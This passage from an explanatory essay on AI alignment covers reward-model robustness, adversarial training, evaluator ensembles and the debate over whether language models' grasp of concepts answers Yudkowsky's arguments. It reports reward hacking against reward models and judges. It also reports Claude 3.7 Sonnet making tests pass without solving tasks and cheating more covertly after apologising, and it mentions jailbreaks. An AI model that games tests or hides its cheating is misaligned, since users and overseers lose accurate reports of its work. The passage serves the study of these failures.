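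Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. Training on word swaps, for example, did not protect well against inserted sentences. Combining methods made the reward models more robust than any single method did, and language models trained against the resulting reward models exploited them less. The word and character attacks tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 in all. With smaller budgets, the models could look more robust than they were.

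Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to attack reward models. They rewarded it for responses that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. The attacks revealed flaws in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79 and 100 percent of the attacks, depending on the model.

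To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to its training data as rejected answers and trained it again from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained against the repaired version kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. The procedure used about three times as much computing time. Adding more responses than that made the results worse, perhaps because the responses were too similar.

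On RewardBench, a standard test in which reward models choose the better of two responses, the repaired model scored 84.0 percent and the ordinary one 83.3 percent. So training on the results of a search helped considerably against later optimization but made almost no difference on ordinary comparisons, which means a developer could hardly detect the improvement from the standard test alone.

The same experiments also test transfer in the other direction. An earlier method, RRM, trains a reward model partly on responses taken at random from other prompts, which are out of place but were not selected for their scores. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM "quite a strong baseline" against reward hacking, though training was much more stable with their own method. Training a reward model on random responses therefore gives some protection against a search for high-scoring responses, but less than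 training it on examples from such a search.

### Ensembles and distance penalties

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues tried two cautious methods, subtracting a penalty when the models disagree and using the lowest score. Disagreement is also a common way to detect unfamiliar inputs, so an ensemble is a remedy for both failures.

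How much an ensemble helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

v = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5, four models reduce the variance to 0.625σ², which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent models. Adding more models with that correlation never makes the group equivalent to more than two independent ones. In a test with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

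Afrin and Shihab then consider a search that keeps the highest-scoring of K candidates. If the errors have light enough tails, the winner's average error is at most

√(2v log K),

apart from any amount that the models add to every answer alike. Under this formula, the panel of four has the same limit with 256 candidates as a single model has with 32. The panel therefore allows a search eight times as large for the same risk, and a larger search uses up the gain.

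They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. The panel picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did, and it overrated its choices less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than the plain average. The panel still picked a correct answer for only 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had one among the 32. A very weak language model wrote the answers, so these figures may not apply to stronger models.

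A more serious limit is that all the judges can share an error. Suppose every judge gives an extra point to confident answers. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that a shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores or disagreements without outside evidence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal had already observed the effect in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially when their members had been pretrained separately, but some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar mistakes.

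Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.05 between disagreement and quality on ordinary responses. On responses from their attacker, the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement was a useful warning there. But the attacker was rewarded for making the two models disagree, so this result doesn't cover bad responses that both models scored highly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise concludes that ensembles cannot eliminate reward hacking without more information about unfamiliar responses.

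Penalizing a system for moving away from a reference model applies a remedy for distribution shift to failures caused by search, because the penalty is meant to keep the system's outputs familiar. A chi-squared penalty worked well in the traffic simulation, but the KL penalty in the experiments by Gao and colleagues did no better than stopping early. Such a penalty can help only if the errors lie among unfamiliar outputs, so it would help little on the two spheres.

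### From attacks to natural photographs

If both failures came from the same weakness, image classifiers that withstand attacks should also do better on newly collected photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. More accurate classifiers usually do better on new photographs too, so the study first estimated how well a classifier of a given accuracy normally does on them. It defined *effective robustness* as any accuracy beyond that. For example, if classifiers that score 76 percent on the standard test normally score 64 percent on a new one, a classifier that scores 76 and 66 has an effective robustness of 2 points.

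On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, effective robustness correlated at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks and at 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Robustness to these artificial changes therefore did little to predict how a classifier would handle the new photographs.

Some other shifts gave different results. Adversarially trained classifiers had an effective robustness of 5 to 7 points on neighboring video frames that look almost the same to people, but they usually started from a lower accuracy, so they often did worse on these frames than ordinary classifiers. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained classifier was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach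 that helped with several natural shifts, but the best such model reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Taori and colleagues also tested classifiers on ImageNet-A, a dataset of natural photographs chosen because a particular classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong. Classifiers more accurate than ResNet-50 improved on this set by at least 8 points for every extra point of ordinary accuracy. Here, general improvement did help with selected inputs. But the photographs were selected against an older classifier, and a new selection against the better ones might have found new errors.

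Adversarial training can even make a classifier more like the army's network. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a simple linear model. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of two features, the tank and the clouds, which always go together in training. An attacker may change the features by a total straight-line distance of ε. If the classifier puts a weight of 1 on the tank and ignores the clouds, the attacker can move the score by ε. If it puts a weight of ½ on each, it gives the same scores in training, but the attacker can move the score by only

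ε √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71ε.

Adversarial training therefore favors the classifier that uses the clouds, and half of that classifier's score is wrong on a sunny day. If the attacker can instead change each feature by up to ε, it can shift both classifiers' scores equally, and adversarial training no longer favors the one that uses the clouds.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, using other researchers' pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. When the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class, an ordinary classifier lost 9.7 percent of its accuracy and one adversarially trained version lost 18.9 percent. Nine of the ten classifiers trained against attacks measured by straight-line distance lost more than the ordinary ones, as did five of the ten trained against the other kind of attack. Blur and noise, which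 leave the link between object and background intact, did not hurt the adversarially trained classifiers disproportionately.

The search in minimax-regret training helped on unselected levels because it could pick or create mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The attacks in Moayeri's experiments made limited changes to an image and usually left the background recognizable. A search seems to help with distribution shift when it can break the misleading correlation. Otherwise, it may strengthen the classifier's reliance on that correlation.

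### Searching for errors in the detector

Yudkowsky expected a detector of uncertain cases to fail in the same way as the concept it protects. Arbital states the argument in terms of people's true values V, the formal target T that developers give an AI, and the AI's current estimate U of that target. The developers hope that the AI will be uncertain about T wherever U differs from V, and will avoid those cases. But a strong search would favor cases where the AI underestimates its uncertainty, and cases where it knows T accurately but T differs from V.

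For example, suppose the developers define human values as whatever human brains want most. A young AI knows little about brains, so it pays attention when people object. Later it scans a brain and concludes that people most want heroin. It is no longer uncertain, so it learns nothing from shouts of "stop!", even though the definition is still wrong. Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve would not help, because the AI could then learn nothing from human objections either. An AI cautious enough to avoid every mistake might never act at all, and its developers might be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe.

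Afrin and Shihab's theorem supports the part of the argument about a mistaken target. If all the judges share an error, they will agree confidently, so their agreement gives no warning. KWIK learning shows that the argument does not prove that every detector must fail, since a search cannot find errors in a detector that has none. However, KWIK's guarantee holds only if the set of rules includes the correct one, and developers would be unsure whether it does.

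An imperfect detector is more likely to fail as the search draws more samples. A detector that catches 999 of every 1,000 wrong acceptances makes them a thousand times rarer, so a search with a thousand times as many samples cancels the gain. But the largest best-of-n search by Gao and colleagues used only 60,000 samples. For the smile classifier with one wrong acceptance in a million, the detector would cut the chance of a wrong result in a search of that size from about 6 percent to 0.006 percent.

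Ordinary training may also miss most of the exploitable errors in a reward model. In a simulated version of their experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for three times the length that gave the best results. On at most 3 percent of prompts, it produced a clearly bad response that the reward model overrated. An attacker trained to find such responses succeeded on more than 90 percent. A detector that works during ordinary training may therefore still fail against a system that searches for its weaknesses.

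Developers could try to measure a panel's remaining errors before relying on it. Afrin and Shihab derive a certificate that puts an upper bound on how badly a search of a given size can go wrong, using pairs of answers and two independent measures of quality. When they tried it on the mathematics problems with 80 pairs, the bound was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Their results also don't cover training in which the language model keeps adapting to the judges and the judges' errors change as a result.

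## Whether language models' grasp of concepts answers the argument

Language models can now answer questions about smiles that no machine could have attempted in 2008, and several critics think this refutes much of *Magical Categories*. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the essay that he would bet on a language model classifying the tiny molecular smiley face correctly, and when he asked one, it did. If a general-purpose model applies "smile" as people would, even to an object nobody has built, the mistake Yudkowsky predicted seems avoidable.

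### The case against the 2008 essay

Yudkowsky had compared the plan of teaching an AI goodness from examples to a chess player, and Turner was joining a discussion about that chess player. Neural networks trained on chess games and positions now play well, and Turner thought this undermined the essay's central point. The best programs also use search and self-play, so their strength doesn't come from the networks alone, but the comparison no longer makes the plan look absurd.

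*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a similar point that the AI researcher Katja Grace made about faces. Early writing on AI alignment warned that leaving a single item out of a description of human values could be disastrous. For example, a powerful agent that valued pleasant experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with copies of the best one. Grace observed that image generators easily produce photorealistic faces. A programmer describing a face by hand might forget the nostrils, but a generator trained on photographs includes them. Davis adds that language models put English adjectives in the conventional order, although their developers never had to program the rule or even know it.

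Matthew Barnett (2023) developed the objection most carefully, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He distinguishes an AI that understands human values from one that makes them available in a form people can use. An AI that only understands them might lie about them or stay silent. MIRI researchers had written about the *value identification problem*, which Barnett describes as the problem of obtaining a function that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Developers could then, in principle, connect that function to a maximizer.

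Barnett thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as human judgment. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they said. He expected developers to be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

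His evidence for what MIRI had expected includes a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher. Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail dramatically at a task like that.

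He also suggests that MIRI's researchers may have been pessimistic because they expected machines to understand language only shortly before reaching general intelligence, too late to use that ability for alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such good language models so early. This situation differs from the one in the 2008 argument, where the AI acquires its goal while it is still too simple to understand what its programmers want.

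### What the concept count was for

Turner's other criticism is that Yudkowsky relied on the enormous number of concepts that fit any training set, and was too pessimistic about the inductive bias that determines which one is learned. An argument from that number alone would wrongly predict that classifiers do badly on new portraits.

But Yudkowsky used the count to show that inductive bias matters. He had done the same in an earlier essay, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, using 24 kinds of day instead of images. In *Magical Categories*, he warned that the learner's bias "may not match what the user has in mind."

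So Turner and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how well the biases of real systems match human concepts. For everyday concepts, Turner is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky wrote that solving the problem would require going beyond induction from human-labeled examples, and he did not suggest that a learned model might handle his test case as easily as one did.

The test is weaker than it appears, though. A language model learns what a smile is from a vast amount of human writing rather than a few thousand labeled photographs, and that writing may well include discussions of Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces. A question about them would then resemble the model's training data. An object that nobody has written about would make a better test, and current models would probably pass many tests of that kind too. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) describes a hypothetical child who asks where to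 find the farm that the family dog went to. The language model correctly inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents.

### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Yudkowsky denies that he expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes someone who endangers their mother by wishing for her to be farther from the center of a building. In a preface he added later, he says the essay is about the complexity of what developers would have to make an AI want, not about what a superintelligence could understand or predict.

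*Magical Categories* is less clear about this. Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning the communication of categories such as "good" that training data can't fully define. This sounds like a claim that the AI will fail to learn what people mean, but it fits the preface because, under Hibbard's plan, the concept is fixed before the more intelligent system exists. That system might understand what the engineers meant and still pursue the flawed concept it received.

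Language models weaken this version of the argument because a good grasp of the concept can now come first, but they don't show that training will turn that grasp into a goal. One reader raised this problem in reply to Turner's comment, arguing that a model trained to earn high ratings would give the answer raters like, and so would answer correctly whatever its goal was. Turner would not accept that description of the model, since he has long argued that training does not generally produce systems that pursue reward for its own sake. Another reader replied that a model could hardly predict people's ratings without learning what people approve of. On either account, the answer is evidence of what the model knows, but it doesn't settle the dispute over what the model pursues.

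The experiments on OpenAI's o3 separated knowing a preference from acting on it, because the model knew what both its grader and other authorities preferred but increasingly followed the grader.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes cases in which chatbots encouraged delusions in vulnerable users (*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*). When asked about this behavior in the abstract, the same models call it harmful and unethical. Yudkowsky and Soares take the contrast as early evidence that knowledge of friendliness does not guarantee friendly behavior.

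That much seems right, but the cases don't establish what caused the behavior. The supplement itself acknowledges that a model might lose access to its knowledge after hours of conversation with a distressed person. That would be a failure due to distribution shift, since a very long conversation differs from the short exchanges in which the model gives good advice. Training that rewarded flattery could also have contributed, which would make optimization partly responsible. Nobody selected the users for their effect on a score, so the cases are more like CoinRun than a search for adversarial examples.

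### What a correct answer tests

Turner chose his question because Yudkowsky had used the example, not because a search had found that the model would get it wrong. Nearly all the ethical questions that people put to GPT-4 are likewise chosen without searching for errors. Good answers to such questions therefore give little evidence about whether the learned concept is accurate on the inputs a maximizer would choose.

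Suppose a model judges 1,000 scenes, drawn at random from some collection, and agrees with people about every one. With 99 percent confidence, its error rate on that collection is then below about 0.46 percent. A search that keeps the best of n scenes can multiply the error rate by up to n, so once n reaches about 220, the test no longer guarantees anything about the result. The model may do much better than this worst case, but the developers would have to run the search to find out.

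This exposes a gap in Barnett's argument. He describes the function that MIRI wanted as one "that can be optimized safely", but his evidence is that GPT-4 judges outcomes about as well as people do, which is a very different standard. People can disagree, overlook things or give in to flattery, so their judgments may also be unsafe to optimize without limit. Barnett anticipates the objection that human-level judgment is not good enough. He replies that Yudkowsky's earlier essays described the difficulty as capturing the judgments an ordinary person would make, and that it is unreasonable to demand much more now.

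His reply is a plausible reading of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. But *Magical Categories* also describes a maximizer that uses the learned concept as its target. Barnett himself lists *edge instantiation*, the tendency of a strong optimizer to choose an extreme case that technically satisfies its goal, among the difficulties that people discussed at the time. A better grasp of ordinary cases may make such errors rarer without removing them.

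Training against language-model judges provides the most direct evidence, because the judge grasps the relevant concept and another system optimizes against it. GPT-4o judges ordinary mathematical answers well but sometimes accepted empty opening phrases as solutions. In the experiments with rubrics, the stronger judge made far fewer mistakes than the weaker one. Better understanding therefore helps against optimization, but it did not make a judge safe against every search in any of these experiments.

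### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Grace's example of photorealistic faces involves a system that generates typical members of a category. Yudkowsky's smile maximizer looks for whatever gets the highest score. A slight change to the formula for penalized training in RLHF covers both. Suppose a system produces each image x with probability proportional to

p(x) · c(x)^λ,

where p(x) is the frequency of the image among photographs and c(x) is the probability of a smile according to a classifier. If the classifier is accurate and λ is 1, Bayes' rule makes this the distribution of photographs that show smiles. The system then generates ordinary smiling people. As λ grows, the score counts for more and the frequency for less, until the system produces only the image with the highest score.

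A small flaw in the classifier can be harmless at the low end of this range and ruin the output at the high end. Suppose half of all images are smiling portraits, which score 0.98, and nearly all the rest are unsmiling portraits, which score 0.02. One image in a billion is a faceless pattern that scores 0.9999. With λ = 1, the system produces smiling portraits 98 percent of the time and the pattern about twice in a billion images. With λ = 100, the pattern appears only about 15 times in a billion. With λ = 1,000, it makes up about half the output, and with λ = 1,500, more than 99.99 percent.

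The classifier is the same throughout. Someone who saw only the images produced with λ = 1 could reasonably conclude that the system had learned what a smile looks like, down to the nostrils, but could not tell from them what a stronger search would produce. Grace's observation is therefore good evidence that learning from data avoids the accidental omissions of a hand-written description, but much weaker evidence about a system that maximizes a learned score.

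Experiments with image classifiers show the difference. The ordinary networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied could recognize real cats, but adjusting random noise to raise the score for "cat" generally produced more noise.

Adversarially trained networks do better, but the searches by Madry and Gaziv that produced meaningful changes all started from real images and stayed close to them. When Reznik and colleagues searched the whole range of an image generator, they found many pictures on which robust classifiers confidently disagreed with each other.

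Developers can also use a generator to keep the results of a search realistic, as Jeanneret and colleagues did with their altered portraits. This protects against patterns that don't look like faces, but not against realistic faces that the classifier gets wrong, and their search found one. It also helps little when an AI has to propose things unlike anything in its training data, such as new medicines or machines, because the most valuable outputs may be unusual.

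### Can training close the gap?

Davis accepted much of the optimistic case about learning complicated concepts but thought it was incomplete. He wrote in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a function that judges natural inputs correctly nearly all the time is still unsafe as the guide for a very large search, because the search will turn up highly optimized inputs that would not occur naturally. On this view, the remaining danger comes from optimization pressure. A description of values that leaves out boredom is wrong about ordinary lives, so ordinary examples can reveal the mistake. But a learned function might judge every ordinary life correctly and go badly wrong only on something that a search constructs.

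He also argued that the evidence from robust classifiers was encouraging, since it suggested that better methods and more computing power might remove most such errors. On this view, whether a learned concept can serve as a safe target depends on how far robust training can go.

A reader's reply to Davis explains why success with images might not carry over. Adversarial training needs a description of the changes an attacker may make. For photographs, researchers allow small changes to the pixels and assume that the correct label stays the same. A superintelligence that optimizes the world could change almost anything, and there is no simple measure of distance for identifying which changes would leave a situation just as good. Developers could ask people to label each new situation instead, but that would be slow, and people may have adversarial examples of their own. Pictures that misled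 both Gaziv's networks and the people who saw them support this second concern.

The same reader suspected that adversarial training treats a symptom. Networks often rely on fine texture where people rely on shape, and they give confident answers when the two conflict. Another reader responded that this difference shrinks in large models. When texture and shape conflict, people go by shape 96 percent of the time. One very large vision model did so 87 percent of the time, the highest figure any model had reached. It isn't clear that size alone produced the improvement, because researchers were also changing training methods and network designs to reduce the reliance on texture.

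The shape results come from pictures that researchers made with two conflicting cues but did not optimize against the model. A model might follow shape as reliably as people do and still make errors that a gradient search could find. The improvement is therefore evidence that models handle distribution shift better, but at most a hopeful sign that they also handle optimization pressure better.

### The argument in 2025

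Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* no longer depends on a smile detector. In the 2008 version, engineers trained a concept and installed it as the AI's goal, whereas in the book, developers train an AI to behave well and the training produces drives that nobody chose. The conclusion, that an AI with alien values would kill everyone, has stayed the same. *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, says that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retells a story that took shape mostly between 2005 and 2008, which is fair to the conclusion but not to the explanation of how the AI gets its values.

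The supplement page *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* illustrates this with an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It suggests that the AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colors, or some mixture of such things. These preferences all lead to a red barn in training, but they would lead to different behavior if the AI became much more intelligent or gained control over what it sees.

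*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* applies the same reasoning to language models. Training data does not clearly distinguish helping people from getting them to say the AI is helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current models are learning to get approval. So far the argument resembles the CoinRun case, where getting the coin and running to the end of the level earned the same reward until the coin moved.

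An analogy with food illustrates the role of optimization. Human ancestors evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods usually provided needed calories. For most of human history, people could only choose among the foods they found. Once they could manufacture food, they made things that taste better than anything in nature and are bad for them, even though their taste for sugar had not changed. Greater intelligence thus creates unfamiliar options and also improves the ability to find the ones that best satisfy an existing drive.

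An AI might do the same with approval. In AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an AI with more power over its surroundings than it had in training finds that the best way to achieve its goal is to drug people so that they express happiness. This closely resembles the later stages of Hibbard's machine. According to the summary, an AI's goals could also be stranger, as far from human flourishing as an artificial sweetener is from sugar.

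The 2025 argument therefore uses distribution shift to explain why the AI's drives differ from the intended ones, and optimization pressure to explain why the difference becomes catastrophic. It matches the 2008 argument in that respect, but it no longer requires the AI to get any concept wrong. An AI could classify every molecular smiley face correctly and still be driven by something else, so Turner's test does not bear directly on the 2025 argument.

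Critics can still object that a model that has learned many human concepts should be more likely to acquire human goals. The supplement grants this in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* but argues that it helps very little. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the improvement to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typos, which would improve the odds astronomically but still leave them hopeless.

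The comparison assumes what it needs to show, because monkeys hit keys at random, whereas training systematically favors some drives over others. The claim that many drives fit the training data counts possibilities, as the 2008 argument did, and the conclusion again depends on inductive bias. Davis makes this objection to the book, citing evidence that separately trained networks often learn similar internal representations. This suggests that the outcome of training is more predictable than Yudkowsky and Soares imply. But in the mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, changing only the random seed could change what an agent pursued. Those agents were tiny and had never encountered human language, so they may be a poor guide to language models, but they show that similar training does not always produce similar goals.

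*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, often cheated on hard programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. One user found that it apologized when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to notice. We would expect this behavior from optimization against an imperfect test, and the apologies suggest that the model did not cheat out of ignorance of what the user wanted.

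The supplement also cites *jailbreaks*, inputs that people devise to make a model ignore its rules. The best jailbreakers often find one within hours of a model's release, so a model that behaves well in ordinary conversations can still have failures that determined people find quickly. But jailbreakers want the model to misbehave. An AI pursuing its own score need not look for the same inputs, so jailbreaks don't show that it would seek out these failures.

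*Alignment will happen by default* draws the opposite lesson from the same generation of models. According to the classic argument, optimizing a proxy will give an AI values that people don't share, but the essay observes that models remain nice and somewhat naive as developers apply more reinforcement learning. This deserves some weight, because the added training is real optimization pressure and the 2008 argument might have led one to expect worse. However, most of the niceness appears in conversations that nobody chose for their difficulty. Models can also be pleasant to talk to while exploiting a programming test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so their pleasantness is a poor measure of what the added training has taught them.
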